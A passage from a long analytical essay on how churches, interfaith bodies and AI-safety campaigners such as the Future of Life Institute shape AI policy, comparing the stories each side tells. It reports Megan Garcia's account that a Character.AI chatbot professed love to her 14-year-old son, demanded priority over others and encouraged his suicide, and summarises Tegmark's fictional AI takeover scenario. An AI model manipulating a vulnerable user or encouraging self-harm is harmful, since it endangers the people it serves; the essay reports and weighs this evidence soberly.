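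A consortium led by Brigham Young University, which belongs to Gong's church, has begun the testing. The other members are Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Their researchers reported in Athens that AI systems show systematic religious bias. They build benchmarks, sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers, to find negative stereotypes and cases where a model leaves out religion when a person would probably have mentioned it. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young, wants governments to help pay for such tests, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Faith Scholars and AI Experts Build Benchmarks* (2026).

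This is a practical demand that a company can meet without slowing down. It also addresses a kind of power that the AI safety campaigners rarely discuss. If millions of people ask a few chatbots about God, the companies that train those chatbots will influence what those people believe.

### Traditions without an official position

Formal statements are harder to find outside Christianity. The widest survey is Richardson's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, an association that tries to bring religious views to the G20. Richardson acknowledges that some traditions have made no formal statement, and for those she relies on individual members.

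For Islam, she cites Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, who argues that people must keep the right to refuse AI, individually and as communities. A government that accepted this would have to ensure, for example, that patients could still see a doctor who did not use AI. She also cites the journalist Mayssoun Olabi, who warns against asking AI for religious rulings because it lacks deep scholarship and experience of life.

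David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology, expects Judaism's most distinctive contribution to come from communal practice. Observant Jews have long decided together which devices they may use on the Sabbath, and other communities could set limits on AI in a similar way. This approach needs little from governments. It would help a family that wants its children to talk less to chatbots, but it could not protect people from a system that their employer or army had chosen.

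Orthodox Christians have a more developed theology of the question. Elizabeta Kitanovich, an Orthodox theologian in Brussels, argues that a machine has no conscience and cannot repent, so it cannot bear responsibility for a decision about someone's life. She concludes that machines may assist human decisions but never replace them.

In October 2025, the Dalai Lama brought together more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers to discuss AI. Many Buddhists want policies that protect people's attention. Sikhs have no single official statement, but Sikh scholars stress accountability and benefits for vulnerable people.

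The Hindu and Shinto entries are weaker evidence. Richardson's main source for Hindu concerns is the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit, a text agreed between governments. Her Shinto entry relies largely on Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, who compares a good AI system to a *kami*, a spirit that looks after one river or village. The comparison is an attractive argument against central control, but Tang does not speak for any Shinto body.

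### Money for organising

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began publishing essays by religious writers in May 2024 and soon began helping to organise meetings. *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* reports that FLI helped organise a gathering of Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria in November 2024, and another of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi in July 2025. In September 2025 FLI worked with a Hindu movement on an event in Haridwar, in northern India, which Stuart Russell and the speaker of the lower house of parliament attended. William Jones, who runs the programme, gave the welcome at a Latter-day Saint conference in Salt Lake City in November 2025, where Gong also spoke.

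The Future of Life Institute then offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000 each, for up to three years, from a total of up to $1.5 million. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* had a deadline of 2 February 2026 and two streams, one for educating and engaging particular religious groups and the other for public outreach and organising among ordinary believers. The institute would initially pay only for the first year, then decide whether the project had made enough progress to continue.

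Applicants had to propose "red lines", meaning uses or kinds of AI that their group would never accept. FLI let them choose their own, but the two examples it gave were the evangelicals' sentence about uncontrollable machines and the scientists' appeal to Leo. It also wanted projects that would promote AI as a tool and oppose systems "designed to replace people wholesale". A Muslim scholar who thought talk of AGI was exaggerated, or a pastor who welcomed AGI, would have struggled to write a convincing application.

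Recipients may not use the money to support political candidates or for lobbying as US law defines it, which mostly means attempts to influence particular legislation. A church could still use its grant to run a public campaign about the dangers of AI, and its members could later write to Congress on their own.

FLI lists sixteen funded projects but not the amounts. If it spent the full $1.5 million, the average grant was just under $94,000. Eleven of the projects are Christian, including one by Latter-day Saints. Two are Muslim, one is Hindu and one is Reform Jewish, while another works with both Christian and Muslim leaders in Africa. The projects vary a lot:

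- The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, will discuss AI on its podcast and in its training for ministry leaders.
- A team at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum for pastors on the dangers of AI companions.
- Islamic scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on Islamic principles for AI.
- A network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries will set red lines. FLI does not name it, but the numbers match those of the World Council of Churches.
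- New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will hold an event in Washington to celebrate Leo's encyclical and unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI".

FLI is therefore paying to promote an encyclical that does not mention superintelligence, which suggests that it values Leo's broader criticism of the industry. FLI made its decisions in May 2026 and asked for early results within a year, so it is too soon to judge the projects. Progress reports go to FLI, which has not promised an independent evaluation.

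### Churches and mosques on the West Coast

FLI funds a pilot called Religious Voices and Responsible AI through a separate programme. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, runs it with AI and Faith, a network of religious people who work on technology. According to the institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), the sites chosen for the first year are non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. These areas have large religious communities close to big technology companies.

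The organisers planned to teach clergy the basics of AI and its risks, and to give them discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for their congregations. A "civic engagement hub" would then show people where to comment on public policy. The scholarly partners include an assistant professor of Islamic ethics at Birmingham and a theologian at Fuller Seminary in California.

*Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the pilot, lists the goals as engaging leaders, equipping them and educating congregations. The institute does not say there how many churches or mosques have taken part, or how it will find out whether anyone learned something or changed their mind. A simple evaluation would survey members before and after the course and compare them with members of similar congregations that had not yet taken it. Without one, the institute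 can show that clergy received materials, but not that the materials had any effect.

Another campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, works more directly with pastors. Its web page *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* offers them sermon starters, a benediction and an eight-week Bible study. The page is unfinished and still has a placeholder where a newspaper quotation should go. The Alliance tells pastors that "Pulpits reach where policy can't." Those who join need not endorse any policy or make a public statement, so the number who sign up will be weak evidence of what they support.

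### The G20 Interfaith Forum

The G20 has no permanent staff, and the country that holds its presidency sets the agenda. The United States held the presidency in 2026 and made AI innovation a priority. The Interfaith Forum, founded in 2014, responded with its first formal policy document on AI, the draft that surveys the religious traditions. Marianna Richardson, the Forum's director of communications, wrote the draft with John Havens, who works on technical standards, and FLI's William Jones.

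The draft asks G20 governments to:

- protect freedom of religion or belief in international frameworks on AI;
- refuse legal personhood to AI systems, so that the companies behind them stay responsible;
- create a global task force on children's wellbeing, and make companies verify that a system is good and safe for young people before they release it widely;
- establish an international standard and regulatory oversight, with a ban on autonomous weapons and free or much cheaper AI for poorer countries.

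The demand about children is the strictest, because the company would have to prove its case before release. But the draft does not recommend a pause or a prohibition on superintelligence. The writers had reason to be mild, since they hoped for "constructive policy dialogue" with an administration that dislikes AI regulation. Even appeals to freedom of religion may struggle to win support. Only 12 of the 38 countries in an alliance that promotes religious freedom signed a 2025 statement on AI, and the United States, whose State Department supports the alliance, did not.

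The writers also ask religious communities to teach people about AI and to develop benchmarks that test whether a model answers questions about religions "from the consensus of their adherents". Catholics could give the testers a catechism, but Jews and Muslims disagree among themselves on many questions, so whoever defined the consensus would gain some power over the dissenters.

The Forum took the draft to several meetings. Wadsworth (2026), in *Muslim Voices on AI, Human Dignity, and the G20 USA Agenda*, describes one with Muslim humanitarian groups in Baltimore on 24 May. The groups worried about power and wealth being concentrated in very few hands, and they preferred campaigns they could win with state and local legislators. Katherine Marshall, the Forum's vice-president, pressed them to say exactly what they wanted governments to do, because moral claims alone rarely persuade anyone.

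Two days later, a meeting at Georgetown University called for enforceable limits, human control of every lethal decision and cooperation between the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Dignity* (Wadsworth, 2026) reports that participants scorned promises to retrain workers. But when they discussed in the closing session where the Forum should concentrate its efforts, they identified a campaign on poor countries' debts as the most promising, not one on AI.

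Richardson's paper was still a draft shortly before the Forum's annual gathering, which opened in Salt Lake City on 15 October. The head of the Muslim World League spoke, and the papal ambassador to the United States read a message from Leo. Church News' *President Oaks welcomes world religious leaders to G20 Interfaith Forum* (2026) quotes a passage from the message about solidarity, religious freedom and the common good. The Forum hopes to influence the G20 leaders when they meet in Miami in December, but it is an informal group and the leaders have no duty to answer it.

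### How positions are reached

A pope can settle the Catholic Church's position without a vote and issue a document for bishops, schools and parishes to teach from. Latter-day Saint leaders have a similar advantage because they can change the handbook that local leaders use.

Southern Baptists have no such authority. Each church governs itself and sends voting representatives, called messengers, to the annual meeting. A committee drafts resolutions, which the messengers may amend, delete or approve one by one (Wingfield, 2026, *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*). Even an approved resolution does not bind the conscience of any Southern Baptist. A former head of the ethics commission wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that a resolution shows the consensus at a particular time. The commission uses resolutions mainly in Washington, where its president called the AI resolution the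 cornerstone of his advocacy.

Unlike an encyclical, a vote shows politicians that ordinary church members agreed to something, although the people who travel to an annual meeting may not be typical. But nobody can make the voters stay focused on AI. In 2026 messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted eleven resolutions, and none of the eleven in the convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI policy. The closest was on why online worship cannot replace a church that meets in person.

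The Interfaith Forum can include almost anyone because its documents are not binding. Its writers produce a draft, ask for comments and revise it. This is a good way to find out what Muslims, Sikhs and Orthodox Christians have in common, but the Forum has no congregations to mobilise afterwards. Outside money matters most to groups like this and to independent churches and mosques, which have no central office to write a curriculum for them.

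### Borrowed messengers

Critics can object that secular campaigners are using religious groups to carry their own message. Some campaigners openly say that clergy are useful. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, as saying that some members of Congress are guided by their faith, "so faith leaders have a real impact in speaking to those people". His group hosts the faith leaders' letter against pre-emption on its website.

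FLI hosted the letter to Trump, and its representatives sent it to journalists. Tegmark appeared with Johnnie Moore at the event in Washington where Moore launched the letter. The letter does not mention FLI.

The G20 draft gives the critics their best evidence. It looks like a survey of independent religious opinion, but it partly repeats what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already published. The draft calls the world's religions "resilient institutions that have for so long cultivated wisdom" and praises their experience of organising communities and tackling questions of "purpose, personhood, and power". FLI had nearly identical sentences on its website before Jones helped to write the draft. Chaudhary's point about the right to refuse AI had also appeared in an essay on FLI's site in 2024. The draft lists FLI among its interfaith groups, although FLI is secular, and describes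 it as the oldest and largest of the AI advocacy organisations.

The reply is that religious people already had these concerns and needed somewhere to voice them. The dates support this, since the Southern Baptists had published their statement and passed their resolution before FLI printed its first religious essay. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology, told Chow that many of them were worried about the rush to push AI through. Michael Toscano, a Catholic, and Brad Littlejohn run a weekly network of religious leaders and policy writers that drafts its own letters.

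The texts also depart from the campaigners' views. The ministers told the president that America must win the AI race, so an organisation that only wanted people to repeat its views would not have chosen them. FLI's call for grants quoted their letter's sentence against uncontrollable machines but left out the one about winning. The Southern Baptist resolution, which Baptists wrote themselves, does not mention AGI or loss of control. The benchmarks for religious bias come from the faith universities, and the campaigners had not been asking for them.

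The critics are wrong about where most of the concerns came from, but partly right about who chose the emphasis. Dignity, work, children and idolatry were religious subjects long before FLI existed, but the race to AGI is FLI's subject, and its grants reward groups that take it up. A campaign can fairly pay for this if people know about it. FLI and the Institute for Security and Technology publish their part in the West Coast pilot, so an imam in Seattle can easily find out who paid for the lesson he is teaching, though his congregation will probably know only if he tells them.

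## Which stories do the Church and the campaigners tell about power?

In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs and raise annual global GDP by 7 per cent. Catholic News Service printed both figures in its report on the 2024 conference where Tegmark asked the Church to argue for a pause. The figures do not show who will decide to dismiss the workers, who will receive the 7 per cent, or whether anyone ought to act.

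A storyteller answers such questions by showing who acts, who suffers, what causes the suffering and what could end it. In one story, factory owners grow rich because the law lets them underpay their workers, so the owners are to blame and the remedy is a better law. In another, the same workers are poor because a new machine has made their skill worthless, so nobody in particular is to blame and the remedy may be training or public support. The wages could be identical in both stories. The storyteller decides who is to blame and what the remedy is by choosing where to begin and whom to include, often before listeners notice that there was a choice.

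Leo and the campaigners both argue this way. The table lists their main stories, and the last row gives one that Leo rejects.

| Story | Who acts | Who suffers | Cause | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Babel | One people with one language and one plan | In Genesis, only the builders; in Francis's version, the bricklayers | Pride | God scatters the builders |
| Nehemiah's wall | Families, each with its own stretch to repair | The people of a ruined city | Defeat and neglect | Shared work |
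| Industrial revolution | Factory owners | Workers and their families | New machines, and no protection for workers | Unions, labour laws and fair wages |
| Nuclear disarmament | Armed states | Potentially everyone | Rivalry between those states | Treaties and inspection |
| Human cloning | The Church, then governments | Nobody, because they acted in time | The money to be made | A ban |
| Gandalf's advice | Ordinary people who might otherwise despair | Those who live after them | Evils too large for anyone to master | Nothing for good; each generation does its part |
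| Megan Garcia's son | A chatbot company | A 14-year-old boy and his family | A product made to seem human, and no law to restrain it | Lawsuits, new laws and pressure from the Church |
| The AI race | Rival companies | Potentially everyone | Competition | A rule that binds every rival |
| Transhumanism | Inventors | Everyone who falls ill, ages and dies | The limits of the human body | Technology |

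### Babel and Jerusalem

The story of Babel takes up nine verses of Genesis. A people with one language settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and start building a city with a tower up to heaven to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them, and the building stops. Leo opens the encyclical with this story and contrasts it with the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Del Brocco (2026), in *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*, reads Leo's Babel as a civilisation driven by "concentration, self-sufficiency and technical mastery". Most people probably saw a shorter version in the news. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), the pope warned that the AI race could become a new Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points.

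Reading the Babel story in Genesis as a story about concentrated power takes some interpretation, because everyone builds together and there is no king, owner or unwilling worker. Later Jewish tradition added a tyrant and the detail that bricks mattered more than men, which Francis used in 2023. Leo also brings in victims when he says, in a passage that Del Brocco quotes, that Babel shows the limits of any effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency". The story's single language may be the closest match to AI. If most of the world put its questions to two or three models, the companies that trained them would influence how people talked about most subjects.

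Legislators can do little with the ending, because only God acts in it. Nehemiah gives them something to imitate. He was cupbearer to the king of Persia and got leave to go to Jerusalem, whose walls lay in ruins. Much of the third chapter of his book lists who repaired which stretch, including priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and a district official with his daughters. They finished in 52 days. A government that followed this pattern would be practising subsidiarity. The reviewer for the Jesuit magazine America thought such images gave the encyclical much of its force, but found its advice on when to give a child a phone unnecessary. For the reviewer, the most important question was "What are we building?", which Leo asks in no. 90 about the great construction sites of the age.

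The rest of Nehemiah's book complicates the story of shared work. The work depended on the permission of an emperor, who gave Nehemiah letters and timber. The nobles of one town refused to join in. While the walls were going up, Nehemiah found that rich Jews were lending to poor ones and taking their fields, and even their children, as security. He made the lenders give the fields back. That episode would help Leo's argument, because sharing out the work had not stopped the rich from gaining power over their neighbours, and somebody with authority had to step in.

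Nehemiah also built the wall to keep enemies out, and he later attacked men who had married foreigners. Leo addressed this difficulty at the launch, saying that the image of walls "does not legitimize closures or divisions". He is entitled to use only part of the story, but others can use the parts he leaves out. A government that wanted to shut out foreign AI could quote Nehemiah, and someone who feared a world regulator could compare it to the Tower of Babel.

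Neither story helps much in understanding loss of control. The Tower of Babel never does anything by itself, and the project fails, while Russell is worried about a project that succeeds.

### What the industrial revolution can teach

At the launch, Leo XIV recalled how Leo XIII had looked at uprooted families and new forms of poverty and understood that the Church "could not remain distant". He said that AI was bringing a transformation "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences". The Church has a good role in this story, because it sees the suffering and speaks up.

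*Rerum novarum* came out rather late, in 1891. Britain had appointed factory inspectors in 1833 and limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours in 1847, and Germany had begun compulsory health insurance in 1883. The encyclical gave Catholics strong reasons to support unions and labour laws, but others had already started the reforms. By speaking so early about AI, Leo XIV is trying to improve on Leo XIII's example as well as follow it.

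The comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution works best on the timing of gains and losses. The economic historian Robert Allen has pointed out that output per worker in Britain rose by nearly half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about an eighth. Wages later caught up, but by then many of the workers who had lived through the change were dead. If AI follows that pattern, a growing economy will do little for people who lose their work in the first twenty years. The comparison also applies to ownership. A mill owner could set the terms because he owned the machines and the weavers had nowhere else to go, and a hospital that depends on one supplier's software is in a similar position to the weavers.

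The remedies may not carry over as well. A mill could not run without workers, so a strike cost the owner money and gave unions bargaining power. If an AI system can do the work, its owner can ignore a strike. The right to form associations, one of Leo XIII's main answers, would then help workers least where AI was most capable, and they would need another source of income or influence, such as a share in owning the systems. Leo XIV's teaching that data belongs in some sense to everyone could support shared ownership.

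Distance also matters, because a British inspector could enter a mill in Manchester but a Peruvian inspector has no right to enter a data centre in Virginia. A loom also did not pursue aims of its own, so someone who learns about AI from the history of factories will be well prepared for low pay but not for a system that its own engineers cannot correct.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

When Leo calls for AI to be "disarmed", he tells a story about armed rivals who could destroy everyone and need an agreement to stop. The nuclear arms race has had a partly happy ending, since the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts, through treaties with each other and decisions to retire old weapons. It is hard to tell how much the Church's long campaign for disarmament contributed. No nuclear-armed state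 has joined the UN ban that the Holy See ratified in 2017.

The older Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a more awkward precedent for anyone worried about concentrated power. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty probably prevented a lot of proliferation. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments expected in the 1960s. But the five still have theirs, and the treaty gives them a legal status no other member can have.

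An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties might license a few laboratories to develop the most powerful systems and forbid everyone else from doing so. That could make a catastrophe less likely, but it could also entrench the companies whose power Leo complains about. The nuclear treaties have only partly achieved his aim of a technology that serves everyone, and campaigners who admire them should explain how an AI version would avoid permanently reserving the technology for a select group.

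The politics of AI and nuclear weapons also differ. Governments built nuclear weapons and did not sell them to the public, while private companies build AI and hundreds of millions of people use it. The diplomats who negotiated over nuclear weapons had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but campaigners against superintelligence have no photographs of a comparable disaster, so they must ask for a treaty based on a prediction.

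### Did the Church stop human cloning?

Tegmark told the 2024 conference a more encouraging story. He said that "you could have made so much money on human cloning", but that the Church came out against it, all countries are against it and "it's illegal everywhere". This is only partly true, but Catholic News Service reported it without checking.

The Vatican's doctrine office condemned human cloning early, in *Donum vitae*, an instruction of February 1987. That was ten years before Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks of that announcement, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and his bioethics commission recommended a ban, mainly because the procedure was unsafe. European states began signing a treaty against it in January 1998. Opposition to human cloning was close to a consensus, and nobody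 can say whether the outcome would have been different without the Church.

Dozens of countries forbid the cloning of babies, but the United States has no federal law against it. Some states ban it, and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. The House voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. The obstacle was research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells and do not implant it in a womb. Many senators wanted to allow research cloning, while the Church and its allies wanted to ban it along with the cloning of babies.

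A United Nations treaty failed over the same dispute. In 2001 France and Germany proposed banning only the cloning of babies, which governments broadly agreed should be banned. The Holy See supported the United States, Costa Rica and others who wanted to ban research cloning too. After four years of argument, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The Church had helped to make cloning disreputable, but its side also helped to prevent the narrower ban by insisting on a wider one. Tegmark did not mention this, although campaigners face the same choice when they decide whether to oppose AGI as well as superintelligence.

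His point about money is the weakest. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a company offering to clone people would have had a very unreliable product and few customers. Firms that clone dogs charge about $50,000 per dog and remain a small business. There was much more money in stem-cell research, and there the Church did not get its way. Britain allowed scientists to clone embryos for it, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on the field despite Catholic opposition.

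AI companies already have an enormous market, and armies want their products. A ban on superintelligence would also have to be more reliable than a ban on human cloning. The cloning ban could continue after a rogue clinic cloned one baby, but the campaigners think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal.

Tegmark's comparison with human cloning is a fair answer to anyone who says that whatever can be built will be built, but it is poor evidence that moral leadership can stop a profitable industry. People have known for decades roughly how one might try to clone a human being, yet no confirmed case exists, even in a rich country with no national law against it.

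### Gandalf

*The Lord of the Rings* attracted more press attention than any other work of art Leo mentions in the encyclical, according to Holy Cross Magazine's *What is 'The Lord of the Rings' Doing*. Leo quotes the book in no. 213, in the chapter on war and diplomacy. ChurchPOP's *Pope Leo Put Gandalf in His First Encyclical* explains that he is answering people who despair because AI and other technology seem too large for ordinary people to resist. He introduces J.R.R. Tolkien as a "twentieth-century Catholic author" and quotes the wizard Gandalf: "It is not our part to master all the tides of the world". Gandalf says people should instead uproot the evil in the fields they know, so that those who come later have clean earth to till.

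Leo's footnote refers to the ninth chapter of Book Five, which Tolkien called "The Last Debate". Gandalf's side has just won a battle but is too weak to win the war. One of its rulers had looked into a *palantír*, a stone that shows distant things, seen the enemy's strength and lost hope. Gandalf agrees with him about the odds but tells the others not to despair. The software company Palantir, which sent an executive to the Vatican's conference in June 2025, took its name from those stones.

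The debate is about how to destroy the Ring, the source of much of the enemy's power. Good characters in the novel refuse to use the Ring even against him because it would corrupt them, and they conclude that nobody should have it. Campaigners take a similar position on superintelligence. But Leo quotes the lines about fields, which better suit his use of the Nehemiah story because they make each person responsible for a manageable piece of work.

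This is sensible advice for a teacher or a hospital manager. It is less adequate if one laboratory could endanger everyone, however well other people tended their own fields. The campaigners still have some use for it, because people who think nothing can be done about AI do not write to their representatives.

### The transhumanist story

Gandalf's remark about not mastering the tides conflicts directly with the hopes of transhumanists. In their story, people suffer because their bodies fall ill and wear out, and inventors will free them. Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known transhumanists, expects humans to merge with machines.

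Leo XIV criticises this story together with posthumanism. His objection to a technology that would remove every weakness suggests that he disputes both the story's cause and its ending. For a Christian, needing other people is part of being human, not simply a fault for engineers to correct. At the launch, Leo said that nobody can be reduced to "productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data", and that a person has a freedom and an inner life that no machine can replace.

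The transhumanist story presents inventors as rescuers. If death is a technical problem and a few companies are close to solving it, then anyone who inspects, taxes or delays them is causing deaths. A person who believes this has a reason to let those companies become very powerful. Leo's objection to the story therefore weakens one argument for letting them do so, even for readers who don't share his theology.

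Transhumanists can reasonably reply that they merely want more of what everyone already wants from medicine. In the same launch speech, Leo praised engineers whose technologies could relieve "immense suffering". A man with Parkinson's disease who gets a brain implant wants to be free of a weakness, and no pope would object. Healing people is hard to distinguish from trying to escape the human condition, and a drug that slowed ageing might count as either.

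Some of the people who lobbied the Vatican would find it hard to side with Leo. Levin, who carried the letter about AGI to Rome, works for Kurzweil's company. Others who fear superintelligence also think a safe version could end disease, so they want to delay it but would regret never getting it.

### Megan Garcia's testimony

Megan Garcia's story is about her son, Sewell Setzer III, who took his own life in Florida in February 2024, when he was 14. In Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother's Call to Action* (2025), she writes that she had noticed him withdrawing and arranged counselling for him, but understood why he was withdrawing only after his death, when she read months of his messages with a Character.AI chatbot. By her account, the chatbot told him that it loved him, asked him to put it before everyone else and encouraged him to end his life.

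Garcia blames a company's decisions and the lack of any American law to protect children from products like its chatbots. She sued the company in October 2024. In September 2025 she told the US Senate that the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain his trust", according to Rome Reports' *Mother of teen urged to suicide by AI bot finds strength*. She wanted the Church to stand up to businesses that profit from loneliness.

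Her contact with the Church began when she wrote to Michael Baggot, an American priest and bioethicist in Rome who studies AI companions. He argues that companies that used to compete for people's attention are now building an "intimacy economy", in which they profit from people's most private thoughts and feelings. He gave her spiritual direction, and she returned to the faith. On the first anniversary of Sewell's death, she attended a Mass for him at St Peter's.

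Garcia's story has since reached people with more power than she has. Catholic News Agency reported that José Pacheco of MIT nearly broke down as he retold it at the Builders AI Forum in November 2025, and that he said it illustrated "how urgent this conversation needs to be". Garcia attended a Vatican conference on children and AI that month. Leo asked governments and international organisations there to update their data protection laws and set ethical standards for AI, according to 9Colonne's *Pope Leo XIV calls for stronger protection of minors*. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo Confronts AI That Lured Teen to Suicide* reports that Garcia told him in a private audience that children were growing attached to systems "not built to keep them safe".

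This account comes from one side of a lawsuit. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, which let Garcia pursue her claims, but the judge did not decide whether they were true. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on what caused Sewell's death. A suicide usually has several causes. The messages are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote to him, but they cannot show what would have happened without it.

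A single death also cannot show how common such harm is. Garcia writes that millions more are at risk. To support that, researchers would have to follow many teenagers who use AI companions and compare them with similar teenagers who do not. How much evidence is needed depends on the remedy. Regulators will recall a cot model after a few babies die in it, without waiting for a national study, because parents can easily buy another. An age limit on companion chatbots is a similar precaution, but a ban on chatbots for everyone would need much better evidence.

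Garcia's story gives less support to Leo's argument about concentration, because Character.AI was a start-up. A government could break up Google and Meta and leave fifty small companies with the same reasons to make lonely children feel loved. Her evidence supports safety tests and legal liability for companies of any size.

### The campaigners' fiction

The Future of Life Institute can also argue without a story. In its September 2025 newsletter, the institute asked readers to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a request that governments agree on clear limits by the end of 2026. More than 70 organisations and 200 experts had backed it. The institute warned of "escalating AI-driven harms" but described no culprit or victim.

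FLI's fiction is more specific. *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Stuart Russell in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones that recognise faces and kill students for their political views. Nobody can work out who sent them. Russell appears at the end to ask for action, and campaigners showed the film in Geneva during UN talks on autonomous weapons. Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0*, published the same year, with a story in which a small team inside a company secretly builds a superhuman AI. The team earns a fortune with it, buys influence through films and news, and eventually controls the world. The AI obeys its owners for nearly the whole story. Of all the campaigners' stories, this one comes closest to Leo's worry about a few people having too much power.

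FLI has also paid others to tell such stories. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues that governments should block the development of AGI and superintelligence and that companies should build controllable tools instead. FLI then ran a contest with more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital media that engaged with the essay. Artists could choose their own characters and plot, but they could guess which message FLI favoured. FLI's religious grants are similar. FLI was open about the contest's purpose, so viewers could find out who had paid.

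Each detail added to a story about an invented future makes it less likely to come true, even though it can make the story feel more likely. Suppose a film needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is about 33 per cent, but a viewer who found each step believable may think the whole sequence is probable. Such a film can help people plan to prevent a disaster by showing how one could happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely the disaster is.

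*Moloch*, the film about an AI race that closed the meeting in October 2026, takes its name from a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. Many people in AI safety know the name from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used it to describe competition that drives everyone to do what none of them wants. Olah's remarks at the encyclical's launch about the incentives of AI companies fit this story. In the story, nobody is especially wicked and no company can safely stop alone, so the remedy is a rule that binds them all.

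Leo judges the people who devise and finance a technology more harshly, because they can be identified and could decide otherwise. Both accounts may be partly true. Competition narrows a company's choices, but its directors chose to enter the race, and they can lobby for or against a common rule.

### Objections to arguing by story

A sceptic could complain that these stories are a substitute for evidence. The complaint is weak against Babel and Gandalf, which nobody offers as data, and stronger against the cloning story, which Tegmark told as history and got partly wrong. The risk with Babel and Gandalf is that listeners mistake a good fit for proof. Babel fits almost any large undertaking, including a cathedral or the United Nations, so the resemblance alone cannot show that an AI project is a bad one. Someone still has to establish that the project concentrates power or harms people.

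Another complaint is that stories need a villain. Garcia's account and the history of the factories both have an obvious one, but in both cases lawmakers were also responsible. Parliaments let mill owners employ small children, and Congress had passed no law on companion chatbots. If people blame one company, its competitors may escape attention. Leo mostly avoids this by spreading responsibility across investors, lawmakers and users. But when so many people are responsible, each can leave it to the others to act.

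The objection that one case is made to stand for many is usually raised against grieving parents, but it applies equally to historical comparisons. Tegmark offered one example of successful restraint, cloning, which people have left alone. Someone who wanted the opposite lesson could choose the printing press, which rulers and popes tried to control for centuries with limited success. To learn how often restraint works, a historian would need a long list of technologies that people tried to stop, including those they failed to stop.

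Statistics also have gaps, because someone must decide what to count. Many of the voiceless people Leo mentioned at the launch will not appear in any company's figures. Character.AI had no reason to publish what its chatbot had written to a 14-year-old. The public knows about those messages because his mother found them and sued the company.

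## Which stories do their opponents tell?

Leo and the campaigners mostly blame people who build AI too fast or for the wrong reasons, while their opponents blame people who want to slow it down. These opponents warn that limits on AI would lead to a world government, let China win, let patients die or shield rich companies from competition. The investor Peter Thiel tells the most elaborate of these stories. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook and spent $15 million on JD Vance's Senate campaign.

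### Thiel's Antichrist

The Antichrist is a figure in Christian teaching who comes to oppose Christ before the Second Coming. Thiel explained his argument about the Antichrist at length in a Hoover Institution interview in October 2024, then gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025. Journalists soon obtained recordings. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the lectures as surprisingly libertarian, because Thiel warns against government overreach and a one-world state. He repeated the series in Rome in March 2026 and lectured again in Nashville that autumn.

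He starts from a gap in two old works of fiction, Vladimir Solovyov's short tale of the Antichrist (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World*, from a few years later. In both, a charming humanitarian becomes ruler of the world, but neither author gives a convincing reason why everyone submits to him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the reason. His argument runs as follows:

1. Since 1945 people have been able to imagine technology destroying the world. Thiel takes the dangers of nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI seriously.
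2. No country can remove such dangers alone, so frightened people will want an authority that covers the whole world. He discusses a 1946 film with the message "one world or none", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that such threats require effective global governance.
3. That authority would have to be very intrusive. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, it would need to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
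4. Nothing could check it, since no other country would be left to oppose it or take in refugees.
5. A tyrant could therefore win power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering to save people. Those who spread the fear and ask for global rules prepare his way, even if they mean well.

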